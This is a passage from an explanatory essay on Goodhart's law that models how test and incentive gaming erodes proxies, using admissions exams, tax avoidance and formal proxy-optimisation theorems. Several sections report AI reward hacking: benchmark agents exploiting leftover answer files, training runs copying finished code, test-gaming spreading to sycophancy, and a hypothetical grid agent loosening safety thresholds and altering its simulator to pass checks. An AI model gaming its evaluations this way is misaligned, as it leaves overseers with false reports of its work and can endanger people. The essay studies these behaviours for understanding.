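| 8 | 0.59 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

In all three columns, R falls as pressure rises. Frankel and Kartik prove this for every r strictly between −1 and 1, as long as there is no noise and the pressure doesn't change knowledge.

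Noise alters the picture when r is positive. Gaming by well-informed applicants then spreads the scores out in roughly the right direction, and this partly drowns the noise. With s at 1, R rises until h reaches

r × variance of noise ÷ (1 − r²)

and falls after that. On a test with as much noise as signal and an r of 0.5, the best amount of gaming is a spread of 0.67, which lifts R from 0.71 to 0.76. So an early rise in R doesn't show that anyone has learned anything.

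If r is negative, R reaches zero when h equals s divided by the size of r. Gaming has to be twice as spread out as knowledge when r = −0.5, and ten times as spread out when r = −0.1. So if h ÷ s keeps growing, even a slight tendency for the less knowledgeable to game more will eventually make the correlation negative. If the ratio levels off before R reaches zero, R stays positive.

In the previous section, heavy-tailed luck made the correlation negative only among applicants above a high bar. Gaming can make it negative across the whole population, even when every distribution involved is normal. A statistician who reported only R squared would miss the change of sign. In the last column, R squared falls from 1 to 0 and then climbs back to 0.16 at λ = 8. It climbs because the score has become informative again, but higher scores now tend to go to applicants who know less.

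The likely sign of r depends on the setting. Frankel and Kartik expect it to be positive for school tests, because richer families can afford both better schooling and more help with test technique. They find a negative r plausible for online marketplaces, because a seller unscrupulous enough to buy fake reviews may also skimp on the product. They do not estimate r in either case. In a college's own applicant pool the sign isn't obvious, since strong applicants may have better tutors but weak applicants have more need of them.

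### What if gaming ability is worth selecting for?

An admissions officer might object that the target is too narrow, and that this explains part of the drop in R. Someone who spends a winter mastering essay templates has shown persistence and an ability to work out what examiners want, and both are useful at college.

The model can accommodate the objection. Suppose the college wants 80 per cent knowledge and 20 per cent gaming ability, or half of each, and the two are unrelated and equally spread out. With no noise and s at 1, the correlation between the score and this broader target is as follows.

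| Gaming spread (h) | R, college wants 80% knowledge | R, college wants 50% knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| No limit | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Some gaming now improves the test. The score is perfect when it mixes knowledge and gaming ability in the proportions the college wants, which are four to one for the first college. As the pressure rises past that point, gaming ability makes up a growing share of the score, and R falls again unless gaming ability is the only thing the college wants. The objection is therefore right about moderate pressure but much weaker about extreme pressure. Frankel and Kartik reach a compatible result for decision-makers: those who put little value on gaming ability should still rely less on the data, while those who value it enough should rely on the data more.

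The best evidence for the objection comes from Brazil. The ENEM, a national exam for students finishing secondary school, began in 1998 as a way to assess schools. In 2009 the government redesigned it for use in university admissions, and the federal universities, which are free and highly selective, adopted it at different times over the following years. About four in five federal university students study in their home state, so the exam was decisive for students in some states and mattered little in others.

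Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, used this to compare changes in results between states whose universities had adopted the exam and other states. Their sample contains about 2.5 million final-year students, from schools where most students took the exam whatever its stakes. They estimate that a complete switch to the ENEM widened the gap between private and public schools by 0.11 standard deviations, or about 9 per cent. Private-school students' scores rose, while public-school students' scores on the core subjects hardly changed. The gap between public schools and private schools with a test-oriented curriculum grew more, by 0.18 standard deviations. A critic of high-stakes testing would predict these results.

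The scores nevertheless became better predictors. The correlation between students' scores and whether they later completed a degree rose by 0.033. Among students who went to college, the correlation with still being there three years later rose by 23 per cent, and the correlation with graduating within five years rose by 62 per cent, from a low base. The results for earnings were inconclusive because many of the students had barely started work.

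Range restriction can't easily explain the improvement, since degree completion is known for everyone who took the exam, including those who never enrolled anywhere. High scorers getting into better courses doesn't seem to explain it either, because scores also became more predictive among students on the same course.

The model allows several explanations, which are hard to tell apart. Higher stakes may have led private-school students to learn more, or to try harder in the exam room, which would raise s. Preparation may also correlate with academic promise, either because both take persistence or because money helps with both. Reyes and colleagues analysed individual questions and found that private-school students had improved on a wide range of skills that schools and colleges teach. The improvements tended to be larger on the skills that best predict success at college. These findings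 fit poorly with the idea that the gains were mostly tricks, and suggest that much of what looks like gaming on this exam belongs in G.

It is less clear how far the finding extends. Students in the low-stakes states were also preparing for exams, because their universities set their own entrance exams and schools taught to those. Reyes and colleagues think the switch mainly changed which exam the private schools concentrated on. The study therefore compares students trained for this exam with students trained for a different one, and is weaker evidence about what would happen if preparation went from nothing to a great deal. It also covers a limited range of pressure. A rise in R between low and high stakes is consistent both with the accelerating example, where R rises between λ = 0 and λ = 1, and with a test where gaming never catches up.

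The wider gap between private and public schools also complicates the meaning of "better". The gap between richer and poorer families grew too, by 0.09 standard deviations. If family money helps students graduate, a score that reflects money more closely will predict graduation more closely, and a college has to decide whether it wants its target to include the effect of family money.

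## Why would gaming grow faster than real improvement?

If the gaming spread keeps outgrowing the signal spread, the reason must lie in how much effort gaming takes, what people learn or what the test covers.

### Studying may get harder faster than gaming does

Suppose an applicant can raise her score by e points through real learning and by h points through gaming. (In this derivation h is one person's gaming, not the spread across people.) Each point is worth λ to her. Learning costs her e^p/p and gaming costs her h^q/q. Both p and q are above 1. (In Frankel and Kartik's model, q was 2.) She chooses e and h to maximise

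λ(e + h) − e^p/p − h^q/q

The next point of learning costs her e^(p−1) and the next point of gaming h^(q−1). Setting each equal to λ gives

e = λ^(1/(p−1)) and h = λ^(1/(q−1))

Gaming grows faster than learning exactly when q is smaller than p, meaning the cost of gaming rises less steeply than the cost of learning. The table uses p = 3 and q = 2, except in the last column, where both exponents are 3.

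| Pressure (λ) | Learning (e) | Gaming (h) | Gaming's share of the gain | Share with equal exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 80% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 91% | 50% |

So divergence isn't automatic, even when gaming takes less effort than learning. If both exponents are 3 and gaming takes a quarter as much effort as learning, gaming's share stays at 67 per cent at every level of pressure.

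These totals are for one applicant, but if applicants differ in proportion, the spreads in gaming and learning grow at the same rates as the totals. If Ben games by 1.5λ and Ada by 0.5λ, the gap in gaming grows from 1 point at λ = 1 to 16 points at λ = 16. If a quick learner gains 1.5√λ and a slow one 0.5√λ, the gap in learning grows only from 1 point to 4. But if Ben always gamed by 5 points more than Ada, whatever the stakes, scores would inflate without further damage to R.

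The exponent q is probably smaller than p, because study is limited by the number of hours in a week, while a memorised essay template is no harder to use the tenth time. The best evidence comes from taxes, where people can respond by changing what they do or what they report. Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, reviews the American reforms of the 1980s, which cut the top rate from 50 per cent in 1986 to 28 per cent in 1988. The reported income of the rich jumped, mostly because they changed the timing of income and moved it out of companies and onto personal tax returns. Work, saving and investment responded much less.

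A flatter cost curve for paperwork would produce this effect, although part of it was temporary. When tax rates change, people bring forward or delay sales of shares, and Slemrod notes that this short-run response is much larger than the permanent one.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested what AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, do when honest work gets harder. It gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 tasks with shortcuts available, such as a leftover file containing the answers. In the harder versions, honest solutions took a median of 23 steps instead of 12, while the shortcuts stayed the same. All 13 models took shortcuts more often. OpenAI's o3, for example, went from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent of runs. This supports the idea that the effort of gaming relative to honest work matters, but the experiment varied the difficulty of the work and not the size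 of the reward, so it doesn't show how steeply the effort needed for either rises.

The equation also treats the two costs as separate, but they are often linked. In *A General Model of the Behavioral Response to Taxation*, Slemrod considers an extreme case in which the cost of avoiding tax depends only on reported income, so someone who earns an extra dollar can hide it at no extra cost. Apart from making people richer or poorer, the tax then has no effect on how much they work, and every other response is avoidance. The same would happen at the college if examiners investigated applicants based only on their final scores. Higher stakes would produce more gaming and no more learning, whatever the exponents.

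### Exploits spread

The cost of gaming can also fall while the stakes stay the same. Every applicant has to learn algebra for herself, but once somebody has worked out a template that examiners like, later applicants can copy it. If gaming costs c × h^q/q, then

h = (λ/c)^(1/(q−1))

With q = 2, gaming doubles each time c halves. This mechanism requires exploits to keep working and to spread faster than good teaching does, but it doesn't require q to be smaller than p.

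Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods*, used American tax records to trace the spread of one such exploit. The Earned Income Tax Credit tops up low earnings by an amount that depends on income, so a certain income produces the largest refund. Self-employed people can simply report that income. In Chicago, 7.4 per cent of claimants were self-employed and reported exactly that income, compared with 0.6 per cent in Rapid City, South Dakota. Nationally, this behaviour almost tripled between 1996 and 2009.

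Differences in incentives can't explain much of the gap between cities, because the federal schedule is the same everywhere and state policies accounted for little of the variation. People who moved to places where the trick was common began to report incomes that earned larger refunds, while people who moved away from those places kept getting the larger refunds. That asymmetry is hard to explain except by knowledge of the trick.

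But knowing about the credit also led people to respond honestly. Employees have little scope to invent their wages, because employers report them to the tax authority. In well-informed neighbourhoods, employees changed how much they really earned, and most of the resulting increase in refunds came from people earning more. Learning how a reward works therefore raises e as well as h.

Measures have decayed in this way in some organisations. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) recounts that peer reviews at General Electric helped to separate competent managers from incompetent ones for the first few years, but then employees learned to arrange good ratings for everybody. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes a longer contest over an American job-training programme. The Department of Labor judged more than 620 local centres partly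 on how many trainees had a job on the day they officially left. The centres learned to choose that day carefully, and the department kept changing its rules. Courty and Marschke attribute the pattern to local managers learning from daily work which actions change the numbers, while the measure's designers find out only afterwards.

In Li and colleagues' formal model, a worker has two tasks and the employer's measure is more sensitive to one of them, but neither side knows which. If the worker games the measure by neglecting one task and nobody notices, he saves effort and also learns which task he can safely neglect in future. That information becomes worthless if the employer replaces the measure.

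Copying complicates the model, because an exploit that everybody knows does not lower R. Suppose a trick is worth 20 points, and knowing it is unrelated to knowing the subject. If knowledge and noise vary as much as they do among the four applicants, R is as follows.

| Share of applicants who know the trick | R |
|---|---|
| None | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.79 |
| Everyone | 0.89 |

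A single exploit therefore lowers R only temporarily. R keeps falling only if people keep finding new exploits, or if some applicants always hear of them later than others.

Finding new ways to game a proxy may get easier with practice. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training AI agents, found that models were copying finished code or retrieving past fixes from a project's history instead of solving programming tasks. Training reinforces whatever earned the reward, so a model that stumbles on such a trick will tend to repeat it. The developers removed the leaks, but a model can keep the habit of gaming after a particular trick stops working. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that a model trained only on gaming code tests also became more sycophantic. Its rate of flattering users rose from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent,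 although nothing had rewarded flattery. Training on flattery raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent.

### What the test leaves out

A test covers only some of what the college wants, and applicants can move effort from the rest into the part it covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do about this. One of their examples is a teacher who can teach basic skills, which a test measures, or higher-order thinking, which no test measures. She would teach some of both for a fixed salary. If the test is exact, the best bonus for each unit of basic skills is

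B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value of one more unit of basic skills, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of thinking. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one raises the cost of the next unit of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of teaching thinking rises as she does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much less thinking she teaches for each extra unit of basic skills.

Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth $100 and a unit of thinking $150. If each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking, the best bonus is $25. If it displaces a whole unit, the formula gives −$50, and the school should pay no bonus, even though its test is perfect. If the teacher dislikes risk, noise in the test makes any positive bonus smaller.

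The result depends on the two kinds of teaching competing for her effort. If they don't affect each other, the school can ignore the untested skill and pay $100. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, the school should pay more than $100. Holmstrom and Milgrom add in a footnote that replacing measurement error in their model with wasteful manipulation of the measure could lead to the same incentives.

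*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that a contract based on something other than the employer's objective generally does not produce the best behaviour, even from a worker who doesn't mind risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes each performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk.

Distortion alone doesn't make divergence accelerate. Suppose learning algebra and learning essay templates raise the score equally at every level of effort, but only algebra adds to knowledge. Half of the gain in score is then worthless, whether the stakes are low or high. Gaming's share grows only if something else changes, for instance if the test covers less and less of what matters.

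### Does coverage shrink as AI agents get more tools?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that coverage does shrink for AI agents. In their version of the multitask model, the quality of an agent's work has N dimensions and the evaluation covers K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. Let a be the share of its priorities that comes from the evaluation, with the rest coming from the designer's aims, which it has absorbed in training. If dimension i is worth wᵢ to the designer and the evaluation rewards it at rᵢ, its distortion index is

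Dᵢ = a × rᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − a) for a covered dimension

Dᵢ = 1 − a for any other

When a is 0.5, an uncovered dimension has an index of 0.5, and a dimension rewarded at three times its true value has an index of 2. Wang and Huang explain sycophancy as a result of over-rewarding. Human raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, so training rewards pleasing people too much. They point out that designers can often calculate rᵢ from the program that scores the agent in training, whereas employers can rarely see as clearly what a bonus scheme rewards.

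With a fixed budget, an index is meaningful only when compared with the others, though they treat an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort. If two equally valuable dimensions have indices of 1 and 0.5, and quality rises with the square root of effort, the first gets 80 per cent of the effort instead of half, even though its index is exactly 1.

The claim about tools comes from counting. With T tools, each tool adds a dimension, since the agent can use it well or badly. A fraction α of the pairs of tools adds another, since the output of one may be the wrong input for the other:

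N ≥ T + α × T(T − 1)/2

The number of pairs of tools grows with the square of the number of tools, T. If checking each dimension takes at least some minimum effort, and the effort available for checking grows more slowly than T squared, coverage (K/N) tends to zero. Suppose a tenth of the pairs interact and evaluators check one dimension per tool. Coverage is then 69 per cent with 10 tools, 17 per cent with 100 and 2 per cent with 1,000.

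The arithmetic is right, but it relies on α staying constant. Wang and Huang argue that α can't be zero, because there would be no point in combining tools that never interact. But α could still shrink as the number of tools grows. If each tool interacts with four others, however many tools there are, N is 3T and coverage stays at a third.

The minimum cost per dimension is also doubtful, because running a finished program on real data tests many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score covers one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator. But the designer's objective in their own model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. A score that matched it would reward every dimension at its true value and distort nothing. Coverage depends on how many qualities affect the score. Real end-to-end tests do miss some, but how many they miss has to be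 measured case by case.

Finally, they conclude that distortion gets worse as coverage falls, but the earlier proposition they cite proves only that incomplete coverage causes some distortion. With no evaluation at all, every index equals 1 − a, so the agent's priorities are in the right proportions. The table shows the share of the best achievable quality that the agent delivers when all dimensions are equally valuable, a is 0.5 and quality rises with the square root of effort.

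| Coverage | Each covered dimension rewarded at its true value | Same total reward, concentrated on what is covered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 89% |
| 33% | 94% | 82% |
| 10% | 96% | 55% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 20% |

In the middle column, the damage peaks at a coverage of one third and fades as coverage falls further, because the evaluation then covers too little of the work to distort it much. The claim holds in the last column, where the full pressure falls on fewer and fewer dimensions. That may well be more realistic for a company that trains hard on one score, but it is an extra assumption.

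Wang and Huang suggest testing this directly by giving the same model more tools and checking whether it does worse on qualities that nobody evaluates, but they leave the test to future work. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start putting effort into making their work harder to evaluate, because honest work brings diminishing returns. They say they haven't proved this conjecture.

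### When a new technology makes gaming cheap

Exploits usually take years to spread, but a technology can make gaming easier for everyone within months, as language models did for job applications. In the model, this lowers c. If q = 2 and the stakes stay the same, a tenfold fall in c leads to ten times as much gaming.

The same technology may make learning easier as well. But reducing the effort required for both by the same proportion still increases gaming more than learning when gaming has the flatter effort curve. Cutting both to a quarter has the same effect as multiplying λ by four, so with p = 3 and q = 2, learning doubles and gaming quadruples. The effect on R depends on who benefits. A tool that multiplies existing gaming ability widens the gaps between applicants, while one that replaces it lets less skilled gamers catch up.

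AI agents also make it easier to look for exploits. *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a 2026 paper on AI agents in software engineering, argues that agents try variations orders of magnitude faster than people do, and that large-scale deployment then spreads the resulting failures quickly.

### What holds gaming back?

Detection can reverse the growth condition, because someone who games a lot is easier to catch. Suppose the risk of punishment adds 0.1 × h⁴/4 to the cost of gaming in the first table. At λ = 1, this lowers gaming's share only from 50 per cent to 48. The share then rises to just 55 per cent at λ = 16, compared with 80 before, and falls to 49 per cent by λ = 100, because the fastest-growing part of the cost, here the h⁴ term, dominates under extreme pressure.

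People respond to the risk of being caught, though not always as intended. Slemrod describes an experiment in which Minnesota warned randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. People on low and middle incomes paid more tax than a control group, especially those with self-employment or farm income, which is easier to hide. High earners reported much less tax than their control group, possibly because they took the warning as the start of a negotiation.

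Evaluators can also block exploits. Thaman restricted the agents' access to files and tightened the checks on their work. This cut the rate of shortcuts from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while task success barely changed. He expects such measures to work less well as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

Exploits run out too. A test has only so many questions with implausible answers, and a taxpayer can't bring forward the same share sale twice. If gaming can add at most 20 points to anyone's score, its standard deviation can't exceed 10 points. If gaming is also unrelated to knowledge, and knowledge and noise have the same spreads as above, R can't fall below 0.67, however high the stakes.

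Real improvement can also become easier. Good teaching spreads by copying, just as tricks do, and someone who knows algebra learns calculus with less effort. Gaming itself may even encourage real improvement. In Slemrod's general model, a higher true income can make tax avoidance cheaper, which gives people another reason to earn. Similarly, an applicant who must understand chemistry to spot the implausible answers has another reason to study it.

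## When does more pressure make the real outcome worse?

Gaming can outgrow learning without anyone learning less. In the effort model above, gaming doesn't make studying any harder, so how much an applicant games has no effect on how much she studies. As long as that holds, more pressure never lowers the target.

R can collapse in the meantime. The table keeps the earlier exponents (p = 3 and q = 2), so learning adds √λ points to everyone's knowledge and gaming adds λ points to the average score. Gaming is unrelated to knowledge. The standard deviation is 10 for knowledge, 5 for noise, and half the average amount of gaming for gaming.

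| Pressure (λ) | Average knowledge | Average score | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 64 | 80 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 70 | 170 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 80 | 480 | 0.05 |

At a pressure of 400, the test is almost useless for ranking applicants, yet on average they know 20 points more than they would without it. A college should therefore drop the test if it wants to find the best applicants, though a government might keep it to get people to learn. It would be a wasteful way to teach, because by the model's formulas for effort, a typical applicant at that pressure puts 30 times as much effort into gaming as into learning.

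### When gaming takes resources from real work

The target itself falls only if gaming uses up something that real work needs, or damages the target directly.

Suppose Ben has 100 hours to divide between study and essay templates, and each activity earns him points equal to the square root of the hours he spends on it. He values a point of knowledge at 1 for its own sake and a point of score at λ, so he maximises

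(1 + λ) × √(hours of study) + λ × √(hours on templates)

With nothing at stake, he studies for all 100 hours and gains 10 points of knowledge. When λ is 1, he studies for 80 hours and gains 8.9. Under extreme pressure, he splits his time almost equally and gains only 7.1, although his score rises by 14.1. Higher stakes might also persuade him to work longer, but under extreme pressure he would have to double his total hours to learn as much as he did with nothing at stake.

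*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines two tasks as substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. Study and templates are substitutes in this sense here.

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a case in which even a tiny incentive can make the work worthless. A builder renovating a house can finish on time, which the owner can measure, and can take care over details, which she can't. He is happy to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them, so without a bonus he will do as she wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, gives him a reason to put all his attention into finishing on time. If a careless job is worth nothing to her, the best bonus is zero. The result is extreme because the builder is indifferent between the two uses of his time. Ben, by contrast, likes knowing things,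 so he gives up only 29 per cent of what he would have learned.

### When gaming does damage directly

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its reward depends on keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages become rarer, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

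*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) retells an older example, the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras. In the story, people began to breed cobras and kill them for the money. If some of the snakes escaped, the bounty would have added to the infestation.

Direct damage can produce an outcome that improves at first and then deteriorates. Return to the applicant whose learning adds √λ points and whose gaming adds λ. Suppose that every 10 points she gains from templates cost her 1 point's worth of a skill that the college values but doesn't test, such as writing an original essay. The target then changes by

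√λ − 0.1 × λ

The real outcome is 2.5 points above its starting value at λ = 25, back at that value at λ = 100, and 20 points below it at λ = 400. If gaming had grown only as fast as learning, the damage would have stayed at a tenth of the gain, and more pressure would always have helped. Faster growth in gaming can therefore worsen the real outcome as well as R, but only if gaming does some harm.

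### A proxy that leaves out part of the target

The best-known model of shared resources in AI is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). It describes the world as a list of attributes. The target is people's utility, which rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, increasing any attribute uses more of them, and each attribute has a lower bound. A designer gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

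Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its lower bound. To prove this, suppose some omitted attribute were still above its bound. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final.

This can happen without any hostility from the robot towards the unmentioned attributes, because they use resources that could raise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "may not even be suboptimal".

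They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. In their simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

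If the lower bounds are zero and the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, the system finishes with 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with 5 units of each of the four attributes. A platform that began with 3 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being would drop from 18 to 14.1. If it began with 2 units each of the first pair and 5 each of the second, its total would rise slightly, from 14 to 14.1.

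### Why the starting point matters

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes the same point with only two features, x and y. The target is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Neth's features are happiness and beauty, but they could equally be the skills a school's pupils need for a test (x) and the skills the test leaves out (y). Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources it uses. The school does best by dividing its 20 units of resources evenly, which brings x and y to about 3.32 each, for a total of 6.64. If it cares only about x, it ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0, because x then uses about 19 units of resources (2^4.25) and y uses 1 (2^0).

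The table follows two schools, one starting at (3, 3) and the other at (2, 2). Both give up untested skills only after running out of spare resources.

| Tested skills (x) | y, from (3, 3) | Target, from (3, 3) | y, from (2, 2) | Target, from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | | | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 2.00 | 5.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
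| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Both schools end in the same state, but the target has fallen from 6 to 4.25 at one and risen from 4 to 4.25 at the other. Whether optimising the proxy did harm therefore depends on where the school started. Both would have done much better to stop early, because gaining the final quarter of a unit of x lowers y by 2 units.

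The harm comes from this worsening rate of exchange. At (4, 2) the school gives up untested skills at a rate of 4 units for each unit of tested skills it gains, and by the end the rate is 19 to 1. If the limit were instead x + y ≤ 6, a school that started at (3, 3) would end at (6, 0) with the same total, so neglecting y would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise attribute over-optimisation to trades that start out worthwhile and become steadily worse.

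The blog post *Constructing Goodhart* argues that most real organisations start on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. Its example is the old story of a Soviet nail factory judged by the number of nails it makes. If the factory's mould produces giant, useless nails, a smaller mould makes more nails, and of a more useful size. But people tend to adopt changes with no downside as soon as they notice them, which leaves only changes that involve a trade-off.

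Pressure doesn't always do immediate harm to a school that starts on the frontier. A perfectionist school might start at x = 1 and y = 4.17, for a total of 5.17. Pressure to raise test results would first increase that total to 6.64, then eventually reduce it to 4.25, where the other schools also end.

In a discussion below the post, one participant adds that people come to trust a proxy because, inside the frontier, x can increase without reducing y, so x and the target rise together. Optimisation then ends the conditions that produced this good record.

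### When is harm guaranteed?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem assumes a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every number v, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have a utility of at least v is closed and bounded. States in this set need not satisfy the lower bounds. Roughly, anyone who keeps moving in one direction must eventually run out of resources or end up with utility below v.

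The theorem states that Compactness holds exactly when incomplete proxies can do unlimited harm. For any such proxy and any level of utility, however low, full optimisation ends at or below that level, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. (Their content example doesn't quite fit the theorem, which assumes that more of an attribute always uses more resources. With a sum of squares, raising an attribute from −1 to 0 frees some.)

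Neth objects that Compactness is too weak to explain actual harm. His two-feature example satisfies it, yet the school that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because y can't fall below zero. If the lower bound were −1, the school would end up worse off, with a total of 3.29.

Neth also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it rules out any utility with a floor. Suppose the school measures its success by 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks states in the same order as x + y, so the school that starts at (3, 3) still ends in a worse state, with success falling from 0.998 to 0.986. But Compactness fails because every state now scores above 0. For v = 0, the set therefore contains every state the school can reach, including states with y arbitrarily far below zero. Neth adds that unbounded utilities cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

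Neither objection invalidates the proof. A theorem about unlimited harm needs a utility that can fall without limit. But the objections show that Compactness does not answer the question most users of a metric face, which is whether they will end up worse off than they are now.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximises the target, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.
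- Actual Balance: at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound at the start, and the start is better than every feasible state in which that same feature is at its lower bound.

Minimal Balance holds in the example because the best state has y at 3.32. Together with the first theorem, it implies that fully optimising the proxy misses the best outcome, which is true of both schools. With y at zero, a school can reach a total of at most 4.25. The school that starts at (3, 3) begins above that total but the one that starts at (2, 2) does not, so Actual Balance holds only for the first school, which ends up worse off.

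Both conditions also hold after the change of scale that made Compactness fail, because Actual Balance depends only on how the target ranks states, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the target's best possible value minus its value after full optimisation of the proxy, which is 2.40 for both schools. Actual proxy loss is the target's starting value minus that final value, which is 1.75 for the school at (3, 3) and −0.25 for the other, where the target improved. When Wang and Huang prove that incomplete evaluation distorts an AI agent's work, they compare the outcome with the best allocation of a fixed budget of effort. They establish an ideal loss, but the agent may still be doing better work than it did before training.

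Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. Suppose there is a third feature, z, which the proxy also ignores, and the limit is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 20. A school that starts with 2 units of each has a total of 6. It could cut y to zero and still reach 6.5 by raising x and z to 3.25 each, or do the same with y and z swapped, so Actual Balance fails. But optimising x drives both y and z to zero and leaves a total of only 4.17. A weaker condition covers this case by requiring only that the start beat every feasible state in which all the unmentioned features are at their lower bounds. By the first theorem, this guarantees harm.

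In either version, the condition contains most of the conclusion. The mathematics shows the outcome of full optimisation, but someone who knows the organisation has to judge whether that outcome is worse than the present one. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. It may gain from accepting slightly less significant papers, but he finds it plausible that no number of papers could make up for minimal significance.

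### Would it help to measure everything?

A proxy can include every feature people care about and still get the trade-offs wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with each of these features but may weigh them differently than people do. They prove that, if the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome as bad as a given level exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier is that bad. Their example is an AI agent running a restaurant, with an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One such proxy would lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

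Giving a neglected feature even a rough weight in the proxy is far better than leaving it out, but it doesn't rule out a bad outcome. In Neth's example, the worst states on the frontier have a total of 4.25, and a proxy that includes y can still lead to them if it overweights x enough. A proxy that gives x twice its proper weight leads to a total of 6.47, barely below the best possible 6.64. Four times the proper weight leads to 6.00, and y falls to zero only at a weight of about 19.

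Cross and colleagues also show that a small error in a proxy can be enough to cause harm if it falls in the wrong place. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches and values three of the four possible settings exactly as people do. It gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide, so full optimisation leads to the collision. Their results establish that such proxies exist, but they stress that they have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one.

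### The case for proxies

Often nobody can compute the target, so the alternative to a proxy is choosing blindly or not choosing. Even where people could work out the target, doing so uses resources. Neth compares the value of those resources with the ideal proxy loss. In his example, finding and maximising the true target is worthwhile only if the resources used are worth less than 2.40 units. Above that, fully optimising x gives a better net result, even though it ruins y.

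Sometimes the extreme choice is the right one. A summary of *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a gambler who doesn't know which of three slot machines pays out and never sees the results. If the chances are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the gambler should put every coin into the most likely machine, which amounts to optimising a proxy without restraint. Spreading the coins would only lower the expected winnings, because the hundredth coin in a machine is worth as much as the first. The school's resources don't keep their value in this way as more of them go to one use.

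Moderate pressure is easier to defend. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy is reliable near the starting point if it counts the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and if the robot doesn't waste resources. For the perfectionist school, resources spent on x initially add nine times as much to the target as the same amount spent on y, so a test of x is the right proxy for a while.

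Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different model. Their agent receives proxy reward, weighted by λ, and is penalised for straying from a harmless default behaviour. They argue that, in complex environments, full optimisation leads to catastrophe unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about the target. But they also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: however little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive λ beat the default, as long as the default policies that look equally good in advance sometimes differ in how well they really do. The theorem doesn't identify the right λ or guarantee that a proxy already in use has one.

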